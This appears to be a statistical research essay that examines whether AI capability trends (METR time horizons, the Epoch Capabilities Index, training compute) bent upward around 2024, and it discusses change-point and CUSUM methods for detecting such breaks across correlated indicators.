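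The November update added much longer tasks, which allow a first check of the speed-up on data that nobody had when the speed-up was announced. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave a forecast based on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The pace since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecast's median was 24 hours, to allow for possible faster growth. According to Faisal's article, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours.

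Extending the trends from Claude Opus 4.5's revised 320 minutes to Astra's release date gives about 13 hours at the old 212-day doubling time, 32 hours at 110 days and 48 hours at 89 days. Astra's result is much closer to the two faster predictions. The comparison is loose because Astra's figure is second-hand and the task suite is new. But the old pace would fit only if the new suite gave horizons three times as long as the old one, and METR's previous change of suite raised recent models' horizons by 55% at most.

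### Five readings and what they predict

The evidence favours a real bend in METR's series, but the several explanations for it imply different future growth. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and gives the horizon a year later.

| Reading | Horizon in September 2027 | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting break: growth moved to a doubling about every 110 days | about 400 hours | The doubling time stays the same as new models arrive |
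| One-off jump: models gained a fixed amount, then returned to 212 days | about 130 hours | Growth well after the jump matches growth before 2024 |
| Smooth acceleration: the doubling time keeps shrinking | more than 400 hours | The best-fitting break date moves later as the record grows |
| Temporary boost from reinforcement learning | between 130 and 400 hours | Growth slows as developers run out of room to expand this kind of training |
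| Change in the ruler: the tasks or their scoring altered the trend | depends on the suite | Other measures, especially of real work, do not speed up |

A single jump in 2024 now looks unlikely, because growth did not return to its old pace in 2025 and 2026, as it should have after a one-time jump. A series of jumps is harder to rule out. The same dispute has come up over Anthropic's models on Epoch-style capability scores. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace, but argues that unreleased models rule this out. With those models included, METR estimates that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

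If growth were accelerating smoothly, doubling times would keep getting shorter. METR's estimate went from 89 days in January to about 110 in November, which doesn't support smooth acceleration, though the two estimates use different task suites and METR corrected its curve-fitting in between. Moss's comparison is consistent with continued acceleration but does not require it.

Reinforcement learning is the most concrete explanation for a boost, and it is also a reason to expect the boost to end. When developers first used it on reasoning and coding tasks, it took up a small part of their computing budget, so they could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. On this view, horizons should return to doubling every seven months or so in 2026 or 2027. They had not done so by METR's November update. Even if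 they do, the gains will remain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months makes horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months would. Someone looking back from 2030 might mistake such a boost for a one-off jump.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up. Newsroom America makes the same contrast with work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. This pattern is better evidence about the cause of the speed-up than about how long it will last, because it fits both a temporary and a lasting effect.

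It also gives the strongest version of the argument that the relationship between measured horizon and practical ability changed. METR scores its tasks automatically, and Kwa notes that anything a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. If developers began to train heavily on tasks like METR's around 2024, an hour of measured horizon would represent less practical ability than before. The bend would be real on METR's tasks, but it would exaggerate the change in what AI can do elsewhere.

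Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives evidence of such a gap. In OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, the length of task its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company cannot show whether the gap opened in 2024, and METR's headline trend is for 50% success. Finding when the gap opened would require scoring models from 2023 onwards on everyday work that developers had not trained them to do, then running the same break test on those scores and METR's.

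## Breaks in capability indices and training compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers far more models and a wider mix of tasks than METR's time horizons, so it is the natural second place to look for a speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI tested for one using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Few benchmarks reach back before 2023, so Epoch included older models with three benchmark scores instead of the usual four, although every model on the frontier had at least four. Keeping only the models that set a record left 17 data points.

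Epoch then searched 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates for the best hinge. Neighbouring candidates were a few hours apart, so the search amounts to far fewer than 5,000 separate attempts. The best date was 8 April 2024, the day before a new version of GPT-4 Turbo came out. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after.

| Curve fitted to the 17 frontier points | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
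|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinge | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

The first two rows are Epoch's. The third comes from fitting a quadratic to the scores in Epoch's table. The hinge does best, but its Bayes factor over the quadratic is only about 2.

### How strong the evidence is

Epoch converts the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the hinge over the line, and the BIC difference into the Bayes factor of 5.7. With only 17 points, ordinary AIC penalises extra parameters too little. The usual small-sample correction, which also counts the noise level as a parameter, reduces the ratio from 13.5 to about 2.

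A test that accounts for the search over dates gives a slightly better result for the hinge. At the best date, the t statistic for the change in slope is 3.2. The 5% threshold is about 3.0, based on the earlier approximation for the maximum of a smooth random curve, adapted to the 17 actual dates and an estimated noise level. The p-value is about 0.04. The threshold and p-value assume independent errors with equal variance, which a frontier series does not have.

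Epoch drew 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the 17 frontier points, and the hinge beat the line on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. Like deleting random points from METR's series, this checks whether the result depends on one or two models. It doesn't measure how often the search would find a hinge by chance. By the approximation above, AIC would prefer a hinge in roughly 30% of unbroken series with these dates, and BIC in roughly 15%. A typical resample also contains only about 11 distinct models, because some points repeat and others are left out. Repeated points make any fit look tighter than it is, which favours the hinge because it has more parameters.

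For its confidence intervals, Epoch resampled the whole set of models, rebuilt the frontier and searched for the date again each time:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

This accounts for chance in which models developers released, the uneven spacing of the frontier and the uncertainty in the date. However, Epoch kept each model's score fixed. If an easy benchmark inflates the scores of a whole generation of models, it inflates them in every resample, and the intervals are too narrow by an unknown amount.

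### The slow stretch before the break

The 8.3 points a year is an average of two very different periods. The table uses the scores in Epoch's December 2025 edition:

| Period | Frontier at the start | Frontier at the end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | 104.0 (Gopher) | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 17 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.4 |
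| April 2024 to November 2025 | 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 17 |

On these numbers, the frontier rose as fast before GPT-4 as it did after April 2024, and more slowly in the year between. Adding a second hinge in spring 2022 lowers the BIC from 47.0 to about 32, a much bigger improvement than the first hinge gave. But the early scores are unreliable. The 90% interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch advises caution with all point estimates from before 2023. These scores are therefore too weak to show a real slowdown in 2022.

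The early scores do matter for interpreting the 2024 break. Someone who trusts them should describe 2024 as a recovery from an unusually slow year, and someone who discards them has only that slow year as a baseline. Either way, the data don't show a long, steady trend of 8 points a year that ended in April 2024. The evidence that growth sped up then is much stronger than the evidence that it became faster than ever before.

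### What happened next

The next table extends the three curves fitted to the 17 points and compares them with later record scores, which Epoch did not have at the time. The actual scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, except for GPT-6 Astra's 166, which is from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Record-setting model | Release | Actual score | Straight line | Hinge | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
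| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 151.5 | 155.3 | 154.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 | 157.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.9 | 158.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 163.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 159.5 | 166.6 | 167.6 |

The straight line is too low every time, and by September the gap is more than six points, or over five months of progress at the recent pace. Differences between editions are usually around a point, too small to explain that gap. The hinge is always within a point and a half. This is better evidence for the faster pace than any statistic from the original fit, because nobody chose the curves after seeing these scores.

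The quadratic does nearly as well, so the 2026 models do not show whether progress changed pace once or kept accelerating. Its last two forecasts are too high, by 0.9 and 1.6 points, which is slight evidence for a steady rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, likewise describes the frontier as advancing linearly, at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

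### Reasoning models and the date of the break

The same page gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and Epoch's preferred explanation for the speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models. But the best hinge date is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and even the latest date in the interval is a few weeks before that release.

The hinge's shape can account for this, because its two lines have to meet and so cannot represent a jump. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, and the best non-reasoning model that month, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7. If growth also rose from 6 to 14 points a year then, the trend lines through these two scores cross half a year earlier, in March 2024. A hinge fit would put the break near March, although the change happened in September.

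A second pattern in Epoch's scores is harder to reconcile with the reasoning explanation. The non-reasoning frontier rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in the eleven months to GPT-4.5. A single slope of 6 points a year for the whole period hides this change from about 1 point a year to 11. Either something began to raise scores before developers released models that reason at length, or GPT-4 was so far ahead that rivals and successors needed a year to pass it. The intervals around the 2023 scores are too wide to rule out either explanation.

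### A planted acceleration

To test how soon an index like the ECI would reveal a new speed-up, Ho and colleagues simulated data in which they knew when it happened. In their worked example, they spread 600 simulated models evenly over 2020 to 2030. The models' true capability rose by 0.55 units a year, the rate in the real data at the time, until the start of 2027, and twice as fast after that. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about a month's progress.

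They also created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant rate, tested each model on a random quarter of them, and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. The detector received only the remaining scores. It used them to estimate capabilities, identified the frontier, fitted a hinge with an unknown date and compared the two slopes. It raised an alarm if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by more than a set factor.

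With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the detector found a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. It was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, and a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly faster than a twofold or eightfold one.

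That last result is odd, because a bigger change in slope should be much easier to see. Noise may have caused many of the early alarms. On data with no acceleration, the detector raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. An alarm is therefore weak evidence. Even if the detector caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of a speed-up by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a probability of 20% to 40%.

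The researchers acknowledge this and recommend the detector for flagging cases to investigate. They call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest replacing it with methods from sequential testing. Epoch AI's summary for general readers repeats the claim of reliable detection in two to three months but leaves out the false alarms. Avoiding false alarms makes detection slower. The CUSUM in the earlier worked example, whose false alarms were centuries apart, needed about nine months to detect a near-doubling even with a known baseline.

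The simulation may also be too easy because the paper's formula adds noise to capability only before the break. If the code does the same, simulated models after the break lie exactly on their new line, and a change would take longer to detect in real models.

When run on the actual scores from 2023 onwards, the detector placed a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That 1.95-times speed-up is just under the researchers' threshold of 2, so the rule would not have flagged this now widely discussed acceleration. With that threshold, the rule would miss about half of all true doublings. Including older models lowered the estimate to about 1.7 times and moved the break to mid-2024. These figures and Epoch's 1.85 come from largely the same benchmark scores, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic.

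### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted AI models they had not been fitted to. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The six in between were a separate line for reasoning models, a line with at most one break, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a line with a slowly growing slope.

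Epoch moved a cut-off forward through each record one observation at a time, as in the earlier check for a smooth acceleration. Its main score, chosen in advance, was the prediction error over the following six months. To see which curves were practically tied, it dropped observations one at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, and checked whether the ranking changed. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

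| Measure | Best-predicting curve |
|---|---|
| ECI | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| WeirdML V2 | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several other curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch declined to give a precise growth rate. It also warned that "reasoning" covers several changes that happened within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

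The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models relies on hindsight. Analysts chose it because reasoning models turned out to matter, but none had been released in June 2024, when the earliest forecasts for the ECI begin. Epoch does not explain how a line for reasoning models makes predictions from data that include none. The finding that a straight line predicted worse than curves that bend does not depend on the split, so it is safer to rely on. The ECI and the mathematics index also share inputs, because both use FrontierMath and two other sets of mathematics problems.

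WeirdML V2 gives models unusual machine-learning problems and five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not targeted these conditions with reinforcement learning. Epoch's caution that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much applies to the other three measures.

Alternatively, WeirdML V2 may have too little data to show an acceleration. Suppose an index on the ECI's scale had six frontier models a year, noise of 1.5 points, and data from one year before the break and about a year and a half after it. By the formula for the smallest detectable change, its slope would have to rise by about 7 points a year to pass a threshold of 3.1. Epoch found a rise of 7.1 points a year on the ECI. An acceleration that large on WeirdML V2 would have had about an even chance of going unnoticed, so the straight line's win is weak evidence about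 whether progress on hard-to-verify tasks has sped up.

### A CUSUM on what the benchmarks have in common

An index such as the ECI gives each model one number, which works only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested whether that pattern broke. He applied principal component analysis to published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. He calls this combination G, after the general factor in human intelligence tests.

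For the CUSUM, he used four benchmarks and the 22 models with scores on all of them. He added the models in order of release, recomputed G's share of the variation at each step, and took the running sum of that share's deviations from its average. The largest excursion came in early 2024. He compared it with excursions in 10,000 random reorderings and found p = 0.004. For the ratio between the first and second components, p was below 0.001.

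Krakauer adds a caveat that undermines both p-values. The sequence is not a standard time series, because each step shares all but one of its models with the step before, and the reordering also confuses a steady trend with a sudden change. The first problem is serious. Even if every model comes from the same population, a cumulative statistic drifts slowly, whereas a shuffled copy jumps about. Slow drift produces a larger CUSUM excursion than random jumps do, so a sequence with no break would usually look significant. Shuffling the models first and then recomputing every window would preserve the overlap. The paper describes its shuffle once as reordering the sequence and once as reordering the models, and only the second would be a fair comparison on this point.

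The change is also small. On the growing set of models, G's share peaked at 95.5% and ended at 93.3%. The fall is larger between two groups that share no models, from 92% for the eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the seven released in the following six months. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 in the first group and 0.73 in the second. But with groups this small, that difference would be only about 0.8 standard errors for a single pair of benchmarks.

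In his appendix, Krakauer tests the components against those from randomly permuted data, and the second component fails in all seven analyses. For the reasoning models, where he sees the clearest signs of a second dimension, he has only four models and four benchmarks, too few to run the test. The early-2024 date therefore doesn't independently confirm the ECI break. His results are a better reason to keep checking whether one number still describes these models, because an index could bend when its benchmarks begin to measure different things.

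### Breaks in training compute

Researchers have claimed breaks in training compute for longer than in any index of capability. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, whose group became Epoch AI, divided the history of machine learning into three eras. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, so annual growth rose from roughly 1.5 times to 4 times. Their third era began in late 2015, when they saw a separate group of models using 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. It is more like the reasoning split than a change of slope, because it depends on sorting models into two groups. When Epoch re-estimated the trend in 2024, it found growth of 4 to 5 times a year for the whole period from 2010, which leaves 2010 as the one large change of slope.

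The current estimate for frontier language models is also a single rate. *Trends in AI* reports that their training compute has grown 5x per year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If capability growth nearly doubled in 2024 while compute kept growing at the same rate, faster scaling of training runs is an unlikely cause. But the growth rate of compute may have changed without anyone being able to detect it in this series.

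Most of the relevant compute figures are missing. Epoch's table of models that METR has tested includes 12 closed models from 2025, but it has compute estimates for only three: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4. For several others, the table gives only a lower limit, that the model very likely used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch lists is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute had kept growing 5 times a year, the largest run should have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. If developers disclosed their compute, 16 months without a new record would be strong evidence of a slowdown. Because they don't, it may only mean that the larger runs are secret.

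The estimates that do exist are noisy. Epoch's range for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is a 90% interval, the standard deviation is about one doubling. Suppose analysts had five such estimates a year, with four years of data before a break and a year and a half after it. The break would pass a detection threshold of 3.1 only if growth fell from 5× a year to about 1.2×, or rose to more than 20×.

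Reinforcement learning has also made it less clear what the series measures. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Epoch assumes that training after the main run added between 1% and 100% to the compute. An error of that size, shared by all reasoning models, would look like a jump in the series in late 2024.

Chip sales are easier to count, and their growth slowed after 2023, when buyers rushed for Nvidia's new H100 chip. This slowdown coincides with the speed-up in the ECI, which is further evidence that computing power alone doesn't explain the speed-up. But the 2023 rate comes from about four quarterly figures in an exceptional year, and chip sales cover running models as well as training them. Measured growth also depends on the unit. *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6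 times.

One possible break in training compute growth has a predicted date. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If nothing replaced the lost growth, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Because Epoch named the year before seeing the data, an analyst could test for a break at that date alone and use the lower critical value for a known break date. Even so, with noise of one doubling and five estimates a year, the slowdown would take about three years to reach significance. Epoch also points out that developers may offset the slowdown by training on more chips at once.

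## Combining several correlated series into one test

The ECI's 2024 break has a p-value of about 0.04 on its own, and a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons would be too small to detect. An analyst with several such series can test them together. Suppose four indices each lie 1.6 standard deviations above their baselines. None passes a one-sided 5% test, which requires 1.64. If their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the noise in half and leaves a shared rise unchanged. The average then lies 3.2 of its own standard deviations above its baseline, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

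If only one of the four indices has changed, pooling it with the other three dilutes the change. If the indices share errors, averaging doesn't cancel them, so the figure of 3.2 is far too high.

The right statistic depends on whether the analyst wants to know if anything has changed, if the series changed on the same date, or which of them changed.

### Has anything changed?

A simple rule is to run a CUSUM on each series and raise an alarm when the total is high enough:

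S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ exceeds b

Each S is the CUSUM of one series, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proved that this rule's detection delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer, whichever series change. Each CUSUM resets separately, so the series can change on different dates.

Summing the evidence across series before running a single CUSUM works much less well when few series change. With charts tuned to a one-sigma shift, a series that has shifted by that much adds 0.5 per observation on average, and an unchanged one subtracts 0.5. If one of four series has shifted, the total falls by an average of 1 per observation, and the CUSUM may never raise an alarm. Separate CUSUMs avoid this because they can't go below zero, but the unchanged series still add noise.

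Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduced that noise by discounting weak evidence. For each candidate break date, they add up a series' observations since that date (in standard deviations from the baseline) and divide by the square root of their number to get U. Their statistic is

Σ ln(1 − q + q × exp(U²/2))

where the sum runs over all the series, a negative U counts as zero, and q is a guess at the fraction of series that changed. The rule uses the candidate date that gives the largest total. With q = 1, each series contributes U²/2. With q = 0.1, a series with U = 1 contributes 0.06 instead of 0.5, while one with U = 4 still contributes 5.7 out of 8.

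They simulated 100 independent series, with false alarms about 5,000 observations apart and a one-sigma shift in some of the series. The average delays, in observations, were:

| Series that changed | Strongest single series | Mixture, q = 0.1 | Summed CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The mixture never performs much worse than the best method. Xie and Siegmund found that guessing q too high seems to do less harm than guessing it too low, and that running two mixtures with different values of q usually shortens the delay further. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) points out that q in this formula is not literally the proportion of affected series, and offers a rule in which q is that proportion.

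Not knowing how much each series will change also costs time. According to Halme and Koivunen, the shortest possible worst-case delay is then roughly

(ln ARL + (n/2) × ln ln ARL) / I

where n is the number of series and I the total evidence per observation. For an ARL of 100 releases and four independent series that each shift by one standard deviation, I is 2. The formula gives 3.8 releases, against 2.3 if the analyst knew the sizes of the shifts. With 100 series and the same total evidence, it gives about 40.

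Newer methods reduce this problem by assuming something about the pattern of changes. Hock Peng Chan's 2017 rule gives little weight to evidence too weak to come from a detectable signal. Yudong Chen, Tengyao Wang and Richard Samworth track many likelihood ratios at once and discard those below a threshold. Another approach estimates each series' change from recent observations, then applies James–Stein shrinkage, which makes the estimates more accurate overall when there are at least three series. Halme and Koivunen compared methods with the total evidence fixed and spread over 1, 25, 50 or all 100 series. The mixture and the rules by Chan and by Chen and colleagues were fastest when one series changed, and the James–Stein method gained as more series changed. A general speed-up in AI would affect most indices, which favours shrinkage or summing.

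A pooled alarm does not show which series changed. To find out, the analyst has to decide about each series separately and control the errors across all those decisions.

### Did the series change on the same date?

If several series share a break, each one helps to date it. *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the shared date. The interval narrows as more series share the break, but not as the record gets longer, because points far from a jump reveal little about its date. The paper applies the method to output growth in three European countries and to US consumption, investment and output.

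In a hinge regression, all the points along both lines help locate the bend. The earlier example, with 18 models before the break and 6 after, had a 95% interval of about 13 months. Combining four independent series of that kind would narrow the interval to about six and a half months.

Dating conventions can cause confusion even when the statistics are right. Estima's *Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, a set of replication files, notes that the paper's published break dates are off by one because of a programming error. Frontier points in the ECI can be months apart, so an analyst should state whether a break date refers to the last point of the old trend or the first point of the new one.

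Much of the earlier literature assumed that the dates were the same. Oka and Perron (2017), in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, proposed a test of that assumption, but it does not cover hinges. Kim, Oka and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, extended the approach to hinges. One of their statistics is

LR = T × (ln|Σ| with shared dates − ln|Σ| with separate dates)

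where T is the number of observations and |Σ|, the determinant of the residuals' covariance matrix, measures the variation that the fitted lines leave unexplained. Forcing the series to share a date always makes the fit somewhat worse, and a large LR means that it makes the fit much worse. If errors persist from one observation to the next, the standard thresholds are unreliable, so the researchers set them with a bootstrap.

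They applied the test to global temperatures and radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors. They take a common break as support for a causal link, because two rising series are less likely to share a break by coincidence than a trend. After removing two natural climate cycles, they concluded that both series began rising faster in the 1960s and more slowly in the 1990s. Beaulieu and colleagues, who tested temperatures alone, found no change in trend after the early 1970s, so whether researchers find a slowdown depends on how they filter and pool the data.

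The test can miss large differences in break dates. For one pair of series in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System*, separate fits dated the break to 1963 in forcing and 1985 in temperature. Two bootstrap versions of the test gave p-values of 0.19 and 0.11, so neither rejected a common date.

AI series are much shorter, so passing such a test would mean little. Two break dates in 2024 are also less surprising than they seem. If neither series had a break and the best-fitting hinge in each fell at random within the same three years, the two dates would be within six months of each other about 30% of the time.

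The series may not all break on the same date. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) gives the example of a common break caused by an oil price shock, which affects every country's output. A new training method spreads more slowly, because developers adopt it at different times and apply it to some skills before others. Summed CUSUMs allow for different break dates, whereas the mixture assumes a single date.

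### What correlation costs

The errors of AI indices are almost certainly correlated. If n series have equally noisy errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, they carry as much information about a shared change as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent series. This follows from the variance of their average, which is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one series. Four series correlated at 0.8 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would be worth only 1.25.

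If the four indices in the opening example had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, their average would lie 1.7 standard deviations above its baseline instead of 3.2. An analyst who assumed independence and tested the average at the 5% level would raise a false alarm 19% of the time. Assuming independence in a CUSUM of the average, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, would cut the average run length from about 930 releases to about 35. With the correlation taken into account, the common-date interval would widen from six and a half months to about 12, barely shorter than the interval from one series.

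Here ρ is the correlation between deviations from each trend, not between scores. Two indices that both rise for three years have highly correlated scores even if their deviations are unrelated. Krakauer's reported correlations between benchmarks, 0.90 and 0.73, are between scores, so they can't be used in the formula.

### Whitening

Statisticians often remove correlation by whitening, which replaces the series with combinations whose errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For two series with noise variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.8, the analyst can use the sum and the difference, which have noise variances of 3.6 and 0.4, and divide each by its standard deviation.

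If both series rise by one unit, the sum moves by 1.05 standard deviations and the difference doesn't move, so the second series adds almost nothing. If only one series rises, the sum moves by 0.53 and the difference by 1.58, which combine to a shift of 1.67. Correlation makes a change in both series harder to detect but a change in only one easier, because the unchanged series can be used to estimate the shared errors.

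*Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* (2020) found the same pattern in simulations with 100 series. Modelling the correlation generally helped more as the correlation grew, but it helped little, or even hurt, when many strongly correlated series changed by similar amounts. A general speed-up in AI would be this kind of change.

Whitening also mixes the series, so a change in one index appears in both the sum and the difference, and the analyst can't tell from the whitened values how many indices changed. *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection* (2019) notes this problem, which matters for methods that look for a change in only a few series.

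The hardest part is estimating the covariance matrix. Halme and Koivunen say that whitening works if the analyst knows the covariance or can estimate it accurately. With 17 points, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.93. If the true correlation is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.93, the analyst will underestimate the noise in the difference between two indices by 40%, and a CUSUM of that difference will raise a false alarm about every 50 releases instead of every 930.

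Combining four indices requires estimating six correlations, and fewer than 17 frontier models may have scores on all four. Estimating the correlations only from data before a suspected break avoids mistaking the bend for correlated errors, but the ECI has only six such points. Fitting a line to them leaves four degrees of freedom, the minimum for inverting the estimated covariance matrix of four series and too few for five.

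It is safer to average the indices' deviations without whitening and set the threshold for a range of correlations. To pass a one-sided 5% test, the average of four must lie 1.30 standard deviations above its baseline if ρ is 0.5, and 1.58 above if ρ is 0.9. These thresholds are close enough that an analyst can use the higher one.

### Do the AI indices corroborate each other?

The ECI, METR's horizons and Epoch AI's mathematics index arguably corroborate one another, because all three sped up despite using different tasks and scoring methods. A flaw in one would not explain the speedup in the other two. Epoch's conclusion also held across all four ways of preparing the data.

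The indices are far from independent, however. METR's horizons are an input to the ECI, which also shares three sets of problems with the mathematics index. All three indices cover many of the same models, so one unusually strong model can raise all of them at once. Suppose each index gave the ECI's p-value of 0.04. The combined p-value would be about 0.001 if their errors were independent, but 0.03 if the errors were correlated at 0.8, which is hardly better than one index alone.

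Shared training targets can also make the indices agree. If reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics caused the speed-up, progress in those fields really did accelerate, but the indices' agreement is weak evidence of a speed-up in other kinds of work.

Sceptics go further and argue that the bend may be a shared measurement artefact, because the size of an index point depends on the assumed S-curve. In 2024, evaluators introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. If the new tests separate models more sharply, and the fitted curves don't fully correct for this, steady progress would start to add more points per year. METR's suite has a similar join between its very short tasks and its longer ones. The indices would then bend together because the same models moved to harder tests at about the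 same time.

This mechanism is plausible, but the distortion would have to be large. To explain the ECI's rise from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a point gained after April 2024 would have to represent only about half as much progress as one gained before. The early scores are too uncertain to rule that out. WeirdML V2 uses one set of problems throughout, as a sceptic would want, and it showed no speed-up. But its result fits both explanations because its conditions are unusual and its record is short.

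The frontier trend bent upward in 2024, at a score of 127. Small models from the leading developers could help to show whether a distorted scale or a change in training caused this. They score lower than frontier models but can receive new training methods at about the same time. A distorted scale would bend a trend at a particular score, whereas a change in training would bend it at a particular date. A distorted scale would therefore be an unlikely cause if small models also sped up in 2024, at scores well below 127, and a likely one if they sped up only when they reached 127.

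### Which series would add more

Three indices whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much evidence of a shared change as 1.15 independent ones. Adding a fourth built from similar benchmarks, with the same correlation, raises this to 1.18. Adding a measure whose errors correlate at only 0.2 with the others instead raises it to about 1.8, provided it underwent the same change.

Such a measure would use different tasks, different scoring and, ideally, problems that developers have not trained on. Expert grades for legal or research work would qualify if graders assessed old and new models together without knowing which was which. Epoch AI says a shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases limited its analysis, and it wants more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. Dropping METR's horizons and the shared mathematics problems from the ECI would take less work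 and would at least remove the overlap in inputs.

Records of completed work, company revenue and AI usage don't depend on an S-curve. They do depend on prices, marketing and how fast customers adopt a product, so they probably respond to better models only after a delay. In a test for one common break date, that delay would wrongly count as disagreement. Kim and colleagues' method can also test whether two breaks are a fixed distance apart, but the analyst would have to choose the distance before looking at the dates.

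## Controlling false alarms across many indicators

A pooled test can show that something changed without showing which series did. To find out, an analyst has to test each series separately, and every test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests 20 independent indicators once at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%.

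Charts that run for years have the same problem. One two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm about every 465 checks. Twenty independent charts together give one about every 23 checks, or just under every six years with quarterly checks. To bring the set back to one false alarm in 465 checks, each chart must average about 9,300 checks between false alarms, which takes a threshold h of about 8. The average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift then grows from about 10 checks to about 16.

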